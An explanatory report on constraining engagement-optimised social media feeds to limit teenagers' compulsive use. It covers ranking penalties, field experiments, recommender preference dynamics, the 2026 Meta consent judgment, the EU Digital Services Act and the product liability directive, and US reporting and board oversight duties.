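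A signal can correlate with a harm without the two changing together. Teenagers who keep reopening the app may be the ones who report losing control, yet a design that slows reopening might leave them just as unable to stop once they are in. To check this, the company has to change the feed for a random group, see whether the signal falls, and then survey the group to see whether loss of control has fallen too. YouTube's engineers made a similar check on a much easier measure. Across 100 past experiments, their predicted changes had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes.

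An engineer can report from an experiment that lowering the limit from 5% to 4% would lose 1.4 minutes a day, but someone with authority has to decide whether that loss is worth accepting to spare 10,000 teenagers in every million.

### Product limits, ranking penalties and launch guardrails

A hard product limit switches a feature off, such as autoplay after midnight. Software can enforce it perfectly because the check uses only data the system already has. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) reports 100% compliance with business rules in a 14-day test on a system that handles more than a billion requests a day. In the autoplay example, the company knows the feature was off, but it still has to find out whether users slept more.

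A ranking penalty interferes less with people who are in no danger, but it controls harm only as well as the company can predict it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the usual penalty method for chatbots gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. A company can add a margin by requiring the top of the estimate's plausible range to be under the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and 4.5% of 2,000 surveyed teenagers lose control. The true figure could plausibly be as high as 5.3%, so the feed fails. If the survey covered 10,000 teenagers, the same 4.5% would pass, because the upper figure would be about 4.8%.

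A launch guardrail blocks any new version that worsens a chosen measure by more than a set amount during its test. Companies already use guardrails to protect revenue. *UGR* (2026) reports that a new ranking system tested on the Chinese shopping site Taobao raised the value of goods sold by 2.1%. Two advertising measures stayed within their required limits, although one fell by 0.93%. A guardrail for loss of control could work the same way, but a launch test of a few weeks is too short for a harm that develops slowly, such as compulsive use.

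For this reason a company also needs a long-running comparison group. Facebook once kept a random set of users on a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active. The quality terms had therefore reduced activity at first and increased it later, as YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos did.

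If a feature is dangerous, using a comparison group means leaving some teenagers on the riskier feed. The company can keep the group small, exclude anyone it knows to be vulnerable, and decide in advance what result would end the comparison.

### Trials on real feeds

Outside researchers can test other ways of ranking a feed without the platform's help by having volunteers install a browser extension that records or rearranges what they see. Most of these studies concern political hostility, not compulsive use, but they are the best public evidence on what a platform gives up when it ranks by something besides engagement.

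*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the ten tweets that the engagement ranking put first for each of 806 Twitter users with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they rated the political ones lower than those in the chronological set.

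Re-sorting the tweets by what each user had said they wanted to see reduced anger. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An objective built from what people say they want would therefore reduce anger but might give users a more one-sided feed.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues then changed what people saw. They recruited 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, a language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them far down the feed for a random half of the participants. After a week, this group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on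 a 100-point scale. In a parallel experiment, people who saw more such posts felt 2.48 degrees colder.

Neither change to the ranking had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. The group shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts it saw, against 4.96% in the comparison group, but the study was too small to determine whether the reranking caused this difference or it arose by chance.

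In a much larger trial, published in March 2026 as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues assigned 9,386 people to one of five alternative rankings or to the normal feed, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for six months around the 2024 US election. The alternatives included promoting constructive posts, demoting insults and adding reliable news. Taken together, they reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. X's own ranking was apparently not maximizing the time these users spent there, so a company that assumes every safety measure reduces engagement may be wrong about its own product.

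Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not measurably change. The extension worked only on computers, and the participants were adults, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers using phones in bed.

Giving up engagement ranking altogether reduces use far more than any of these measures. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months, as Cunningham and colleagues report. A company that tells a court it cannot afford safety may be basing that claim on the losses from a chronological feed, when the plaintiff has asked for a modest penalty in the ranking objective.

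### When recommendations change what people want

A penalty can also fail because the feed changes its users. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, a team that included three Meta employees, studied a recommender that never suggests anything harmful. Its users can still find harmful material elsewhere. Let p be the chance that a user clicks on a recommendation, and h the harmful share of what the user picks when looking elsewhere. The chance of harm is then (1 − p) × h, and the penalised score is

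p − λ(1 − p)h

If h never changes, a higher p always means a higher score, whatever λ is, because each extra click also keeps a user away from the harmful material. The optimizer therefore recommends exactly what it would recommend with no penalty.

The result is different if recommendations shape tastes. Suppose ordinary videos get clicks 80% of the time and h is 10%, so the chance of harm is 2%. More extreme videos get clicks 82% of the time. A model that treats tastes as fixed predicts that they will cut the chance of harm to 1.8%. But if watching them raises h to 20%, the chance of harm rises to 3.6%.

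Chee and colleagues proved that an obvious repair can also do arbitrarily badly. The software finds the best recommendations for current tastes, updates the tastes, and repeats, without considering how its next choice will change tastes again. A method that works out each policy's long-run effect before choosing did better. In simulations based on film ratings, where "harmful" meant a severe parental warning, the chance of harm for action films was 5.5% with this method, compared with 7% with the repeated method, and clicks were also higher. Harm did not fall for fantasy films. All the changes in taste were simulated, so the film results support adopting the new method less strongly than the proofs support caution.

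A field experiment in China shows the same kind of failure with real users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In 2022, the platform recorded 28 celebrities gently telling viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software raised the ranking of these clips for a random group of users until each user had received one. Late-night use rose 14.75% and total use rose 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

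According to the researchers, the system had rarely shown some of these users celebrity videos, so it had never learned that they liked them. It learned this from the reminders and then showed them more celebrity content. Because the objective still rewarded viewing, data from the sleep campaign made the system better at keeping people awake. A limit on late-night minutes would have revealed the problem in the first week, while a count of people who received a reminder would have made the campaign look successful.

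Removing the cause of a harm may not reverse the harm. In a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching people from a chronological feed to the platform's ranked one moved their political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching others from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises the result. If compulsive habits behave similarly, a penalty added to the objective two years late will protect new users better than existing ones.

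### Rare harms and measures that go wrong

Some harms are too rare for the method to work as described. If one teenager in 10,000 attempts suicide during a test, a company would need about 470,000 teenagers in each group to detect a design that halves the rate. It would also have to wait for the attempts to happen. For harms this grave, a hard limit based on weaker evidence makes more sense than a carefully tuned λ.

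Averages can also hide concentrated harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. A company can apply the limit to the worst-affected group instead. In 2021, YouTube researchers described a similar approach, a recommender change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

Once a signal affects the ranking, people start to manipulate it. Users report posts they merely disagree with, so some platforms cap the influence of reports or give less weight to users who abuse them. The optimizer can also exploit a weak signal without anyone intending it. If the penalty applies only to viewing after midnight, a feed that keeps teenagers watching until 11:59 receives no penalty. Staff can manipulate a signal too, by testing several versions of a survey question and keeping the one that produces the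 lowest measure of harm.

Harm may also move somewhere the company isn't measuring, such as a second account, a rival's app or the hour before school. The company can check for second accounts itself and ask about the others in the survey.

Whether a safety measure is eventually profitable depends on the harm it addresses. Removing clickbait helps keep users because few people want it. But some of the minutes lost by limiting compulsive viewing come from people who cannot stop, and those minutes may never return as voluntary viewing. Facebook's two-year result is therefore weak support for promising shareholders that a limit on compulsive use will be profitable.

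### Why findings stall

None of these technical problems explains why a company would go years without acting on a finding. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues report 2022 interviews with 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. The interviews were about fairness between groups of users or creators, but the same teams would have to handle a finding about compulsive use.

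All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. The company's fairness specialists typically saw a system only after it had gone live for testing, and sometimes commented on a design that engineers had already replaced. Most engineers could decide whether to follow the advice. One said the team would normally just remove a single feature if asked, but anything requiring a lot of work needed "another broader discussion". Half had trouble reusing earlier fairness work because nobody had documented it properly.

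The same engineers spoke warmly of their lawyers. Legal staff got involved at the start, when a team asked for data, and gave reasons for their decisions. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no,'" one engineer said. Eleven interviews cannot show how common any of this is, but the contrast suggests turning a finding into a limit, such as 5%, that a new version must meet before launch. Such a limit would be as clear as the lawyers' "no", whereas a paragraph of advice that reaches engineers after launch competes with everything else they have to do.

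Incentives also matter. One engineer wanted more time for fairness work but accepted that the company saw work on "important" metrics as having more impact. Someone whose promotion depends on viewing time has little reason to look for a constraint that will reduce it.

### A record of the decision

A company that wants to show later that it considered a finding needs more than a copy of the report. For the dial, an adequate record might contain the following:

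| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The survey questions, dates, sample and result (8% at setting 10), including earlier drafts |
| Recipients | The vice-president and the engineer who sets the weights, with the date each received it |
| Options | Every setting tested, with its minutes and its rate of lost control |
| Decision | A limit of 5%, who chose it, and why they rejected 4% |
| Disagreement | The researcher's view that 5% is too high, in the researcher's own words |
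| Implementation | The version of the ranking code that first applied the limit, and the value of λ |
| Follow-up | Results from the comparison group, and the date of the next review |

Companies may find the implementation entry easiest to leave out, because the executives who make the decision do not write the code. Without that entry, a company could prove that it agreed to reduce compulsive use, but not that it changed the ranking formula.

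Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors suggest that the record can also hurt the company. If the company chooses 5% and a teenager still loses control, a jury can see what the company weighed and may decide that 4% was worth another 1.4 minutes.

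## Which laws and court orders make companies act on their findings?

A company that sets itself a limit of 5% can drop it the following week, unless somebody outside the company can enforce it. Meta gave outsiders that power over parts of Facebook and Instagram on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the states' trial. It agreed to a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court enters as its own enforceable order. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026). Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, as EFF (2026) notes. (Texas made a separate agreement with Meta.)

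Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge did not decide whether there had been any. The parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) states that, to be approved, the settlement must be "fair, reasonable and equitable", must not violate the law or public policy, and must come within the general scope of the case. This test allowed the states to obtain more than they might have won. The judge had confined their unfairness claims to a few features, but the settlement limits when and for how long teenagers can use the apps as a whole.

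### The limits on Facebook and Instagram

Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). TikTok and Google would each also have to pay about $5.3 billion (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Some of the limits on teenagers' use also depend on these rivals (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*).

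| Default for users under 18 | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, silence notifications at night and during school hours, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

Most of these are hard limits on the product, and none sets a weight in the ranking formula. The daily limit can still change how much watch time a harmful design adds. Suppose the hypothetical company's design A beats design B on average daily watch time only because three teenagers in every hundred watch 187 minutes a day under A and 120 under B. With a two-hour limit, they stop at 120 minutes under either design. A's average falls from 50 minutes to 48, the same as B's, and the company no longer has a reason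 to prefer it. But if A's lead comes from ordinary users who watch 42 minutes instead of 40, the limit makes no difference.

The limit has two gaps. It does not count video or audio that lasts at least 22 minutes, so an optimizer that maximises minutes would score higher by steering heavy users towards longer videos. It also protects only users whom Meta identifies as minors. Under the terms EFF quotes, Meta's own age checks may still mistake up to 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 5% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults after two years, not counting those who cheat the checks.

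One term does remove the ranking objective, by requiring Meta to offer teenagers a non-personalised feed that shows posts from friends and accounts they follow in chronological order. Meta has four months from the effective date, which is 27 August according to PPC Land's account of the payment schedule, so the option is due by late December 2026. The setting must be clearly labelled and no more than three taps away. That should help, but teenagers who do nothing will still get the ranked feed, and hardly any used Meta's earlier optional tools.

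### What Meta must do with its research

Clauses II.B.5, II.E.3 and II.F.3 of the judgment require Meta to study the effects of its measures for teenagers and to consider changing those measures.

Clause II.B.5 of the settlement covers "productive pauses." The app pauses briefly after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and shows a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. If Meta studies the pauses and changes nothing, it is presumed to have complied with the judgment as long as it documents why. For example, if Meta found that the brief pause leads 2% of teenagers to close the app and that a one-minute pause would lead 10% to do so, it could keep the brief pause, write that a longer one would annoy people, and start any dispute with the presumption in its favor.

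The clause is still useful because a company that has to run a study cannot avoid the result by never commissioning it. If the company then does nothing, its written reason would be evidence in a later court case of what it knew, when it knew it, and what it prioritized instead. Individuals and school districts can still sue Meta, and that evidence could help them more than it helps the states that negotiated the clause.

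Under Clause III of the settlement, Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices choose an independent auditor. The auditor gets access to staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can take concerns directly to the states. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta must draw up a corrective plan if the auditor finds a material weakness, but that the auditor's recommendations are otherwise "non-binding". The auditor checks whether Meta has carried out the agreed terms, so a ranking objective that the terms do not mention could pass every audit.

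The auditor cannot read privileged documents. If lawyers advised researchers to remove a finding, as Meta's lawyers allegedly did, the auditor might see that the finding was missing but could not read the advice.

The states must also keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix. Parents will probably not see the data. Outside findings may come from a new foundation, which Scientific American reports will study teenagers' well-being online, although the judgment's main clauses do not mention a foundation.

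### Is it a good bargain?

James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the Meta settlement proof that "the prospect of paying real money works". A colleague told Jackson (2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*) that the settlement was imperfect but included many protections the group had fought for, such as safety by default. Few people used Meta's optional tools, which supports the group's case for defaults.

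The money is a weaker incentive. At Meta's revenue rate in the first half of 2025, the guaranteed $1.21 billion a year is about two and a half days' revenue. More importantly, the payment punishes past conduct but doesn't depend on future harm, so Meta owes the same amount whether 8% of teenagers lose control or 5%.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants "effectiveness obligations", under which someone independent would measure whether young people suffer less harm. These would address the settlement's main weakness, which is that it requires specific features but not specific results. If Meta had to keep loss of control below 5%, it would have to change the ranking whenever time limits and pauses were not enough. Measuring this would require a survey that Meta could not reword to get a better result.

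Other critics point to what the deal omits. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes that it does not restrict infinite scroll. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law thinks it relies on parents instead of addressing "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving". EPIC also wants limits on the underlying data practices.

EFF objects for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that age checks threaten every adult's anonymity, that the time limits don't account for teenagers who use the apps for school or activism, and that an attorney general could press Meta to hide lawful posts about sexuality or abortion. These problems are real even if the limits work, and some of them affect adults, who get no new protection.

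Calvert reports the objection that the First Amendment would prevent a legislature from imposing some of the terms. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, concludes instead that Meta, by asking a court to approve the terms, has admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. The settlement gives little support to either view, because companies often agree to terms that nobody could have forced on them, and their agreement does not test whether the terms could have been imposed.

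Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, because teenagers who meet a restriction on one app "simply move to another". That is plausible, and it also suits Meta, which would otherwise lose viewing time to its competitors. Oddly, even if Meta's research showed that a one-hour limit was much safer, the settlement would not require one until Meta's competitors joined.

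### Who must act, and when?

The consent judgment binds one company for ten years. Several statutes impose more general duties on companies that have discovered a danger or should look for one.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who has it | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, articles 34 and 35 | Having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Very large platforms and search engines | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
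| EU product liability directive | Injury by a defective product | Manufacturers and, in some cases, importers and sellers | Compensation |
| California's SB 53 | Training one of the most computationally demanding AI models, or a serious incident involving one | AI developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Information pointing to a substantial hazard or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers | Up to $17.15 million for a related series of violations |
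| US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Information pointing to a substantial risk from a chemical | Makers, processors and distributors | About $50,000 a day per violation |

### Europe's duty to look for harm and reduce it

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to assess the systemic risks of its service every year, even if no one has yet found a harm, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to mental well-being and harm to minors. The platform must consider how its recommender system contributes to them and keep the supporting documents for at least three years. A company that cancelled its survey to avoid an awkward figure would risk breaching this article.

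Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that the platform has identified. Its list of possible measures includes testing and adapting the recommender system, so a regulator can address the system's objective without reading the law broadly. If the hypothetical company were large enough for the act to apply, it would have trouble defending a warning that cuts loss of control to 7% when design B would cut it to 5% and reduce viewing by only two minutes a day. The company could argue that switching to design B would be disproportionate, but those numbers would make the argument weak.

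The European Commission, which enforces these articles, has made three preliminary findings on them about addictive design and recommendations in 2026:

- On 6 February it found that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also said that TikTok's own risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.
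- On 10 July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook (Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026)). The Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or face a fine of up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026). The features at issue also include personalised recommendation algorithms, as MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) notes.
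- In November it turned to TikTok's ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender system, and Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told the company to change the feed.

The November finding comes closest to a regulator telling a company that its objective is unlawful. But a preliminary finding is only a formal accusation, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The process is also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took almost three years to make the accusation about rabbit holes.

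The act has worked much faster on a new feature, because stopping a launch is easier than changing a feed on which a company's whole business depends. In April 2024, without first submitting a risk assessment, TikTok launched a programme in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew it within days and in August made a binding promise not to bring it back.

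### The new product liability directive

The EU's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if people use it over the internet, but excludes information such as the content of a media file. A court could therefore treat a feed's ranking software as a product, but not the videos it ranks. American courts have struggled to separate design from content in this way, and European courts have not yet decided how the directive applies to feeds.

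Under the directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which can include internal research, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. The disclosure rule is a larger change than it would be in the United States, because many European legal systems have given plaintiffs little access to an opponent's files.

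The court also presumes causation when a product is defective and the injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. A teenager who proved design A defective could rely on this presumption, and the company would have to rebut it. The company could try to use its own experiment, which links only three in eight cases under A to the choice of A over B. The survey might then help the company contest causation, even if it also helped the teenager prove the defect.

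The directive compensates psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so a survey answer about losing control would not be enough. Nor does it make a company do research. The duty to disclose covers evidence the company has, and a company that never asked the question has nothing to hand over. A company can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but that defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what its own staff had read. (Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances.)

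A court that awards compensation under the directive does not order the company to change its product. The company can pay and leave the product as it is, and it has a financial reason to change the objective only if it expects enough claims.

### American duties to report

The older American statutes were written for physical products, and their strength is that they make companies disclose internal findings quickly. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must "immediately" tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product could be seriously dangerous. The agency's rules give the company 24 hours to report, after an investigation that should normally take no more than ten working days.

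The same rules address cases where only some employees know about a problem. The agency treats a company as having the information once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance, and normally allows five working days for it to get from there to the chief executive or whoever handles reports. If the rules covered feeds, the five days would start once the researcher had the 8% figure, even though the engineer had never heard of it.

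Peloton had received more than 150 reports of its Tread+ treadmill pulling people and objects underneath, including one of a child's death, by the time it told the Consumer Product Safety Commission about the hazard. In 2023 it agreed to pay about $19 million over allegations that it had reported too late and had distributed recalled treadmills. A report can also lead to a change in the product, because the commission can order a company to repair it, replace it or refund its price. But a social media feed is not obviously a "consumer product" under the Consumer Product Safety Act, and the commission has not regulated feeds as such.

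Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act imposes a similar duty to report for chemicals. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects over allegations that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The information included evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. In the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency offered companies reduced penalties for overdue reports and received more than 10,000. So companies do not always comply with a duty to report, at least when only they know there is something to report.

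California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks.

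SB 53 does not cover most of the disputes over chatbots and teenagers, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. A model that flatters thousands of troubled users one at a time does not fit that definition. For the risks it covers, the law can do more than produce reports, because a developer that promises to hold back a model after a particular test result can be penalised for releasing it anyway. However, the developer writes the promise, so it has a reason to word it loosely.

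### What directors have to hear

A finding can also fail to reach the board. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance, and must not consciously ignore that information. Shareholders seldom win these cases because they must prove more than carelessness.

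*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more concrete. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but according to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because Blue Bell made only ice cream, and its directors could not leave the safety of that product entirely to management.

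In 2023 a Delaware judge held in the *McDonald's* litigation that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. Shareholders had accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An officer who sees a serious warning sign must deal with it or report it upwards. If the hypothetical company's vice-president is an officer, this duty covers the step at which the survey is most likely to stall. But the same judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings, and the duty does not require the best response available.

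The duty mainly concerns breaches of law, and courts leave ordinary business risks to the directors' judgement. A board that knew a feed encouraged compulsive use could once have treated this as a reputational problem, but after two verdicts and a consent judgment it is plainly a legal risk as well. A court order makes it easier for shareholders to bring claims against directors. Facebook's shareholders sued its directors over the company's alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order, and the case settled during trial in 2025 for $190 million. The money from these suits goes to the company, so injured teenagers receive none of it.

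### From the report to the ranking

Among these rules, only article 35 of the Digital Services Act both names recommender systems and lets a regulator penalise a company for leaving a harmful one unchanged. The consent judgment affects Meta's objective only marginally, through the daily limit and the optional feed. The product liability directive can make a harmful objective expensive. Section 15(b) could force a company to change a treadmill but probably not a feed. Section 8(e), most of SB 53 and the directors' duty pass information to someone who may or may not act on it.

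Each of these rules would require the hypothetical company to do something different with its 8% and 5% figures. Under a reporting statute, it would have to send both figures to an agency but could keep shipping design A while it waited for an answer. Under a clause like II.B.5, it would have to write a memo explaining why it had kept A. Under article 35, it would have to persuade a regulator that two minutes of viewing a day justified leaving three more teenagers in every hundred unable to stop.
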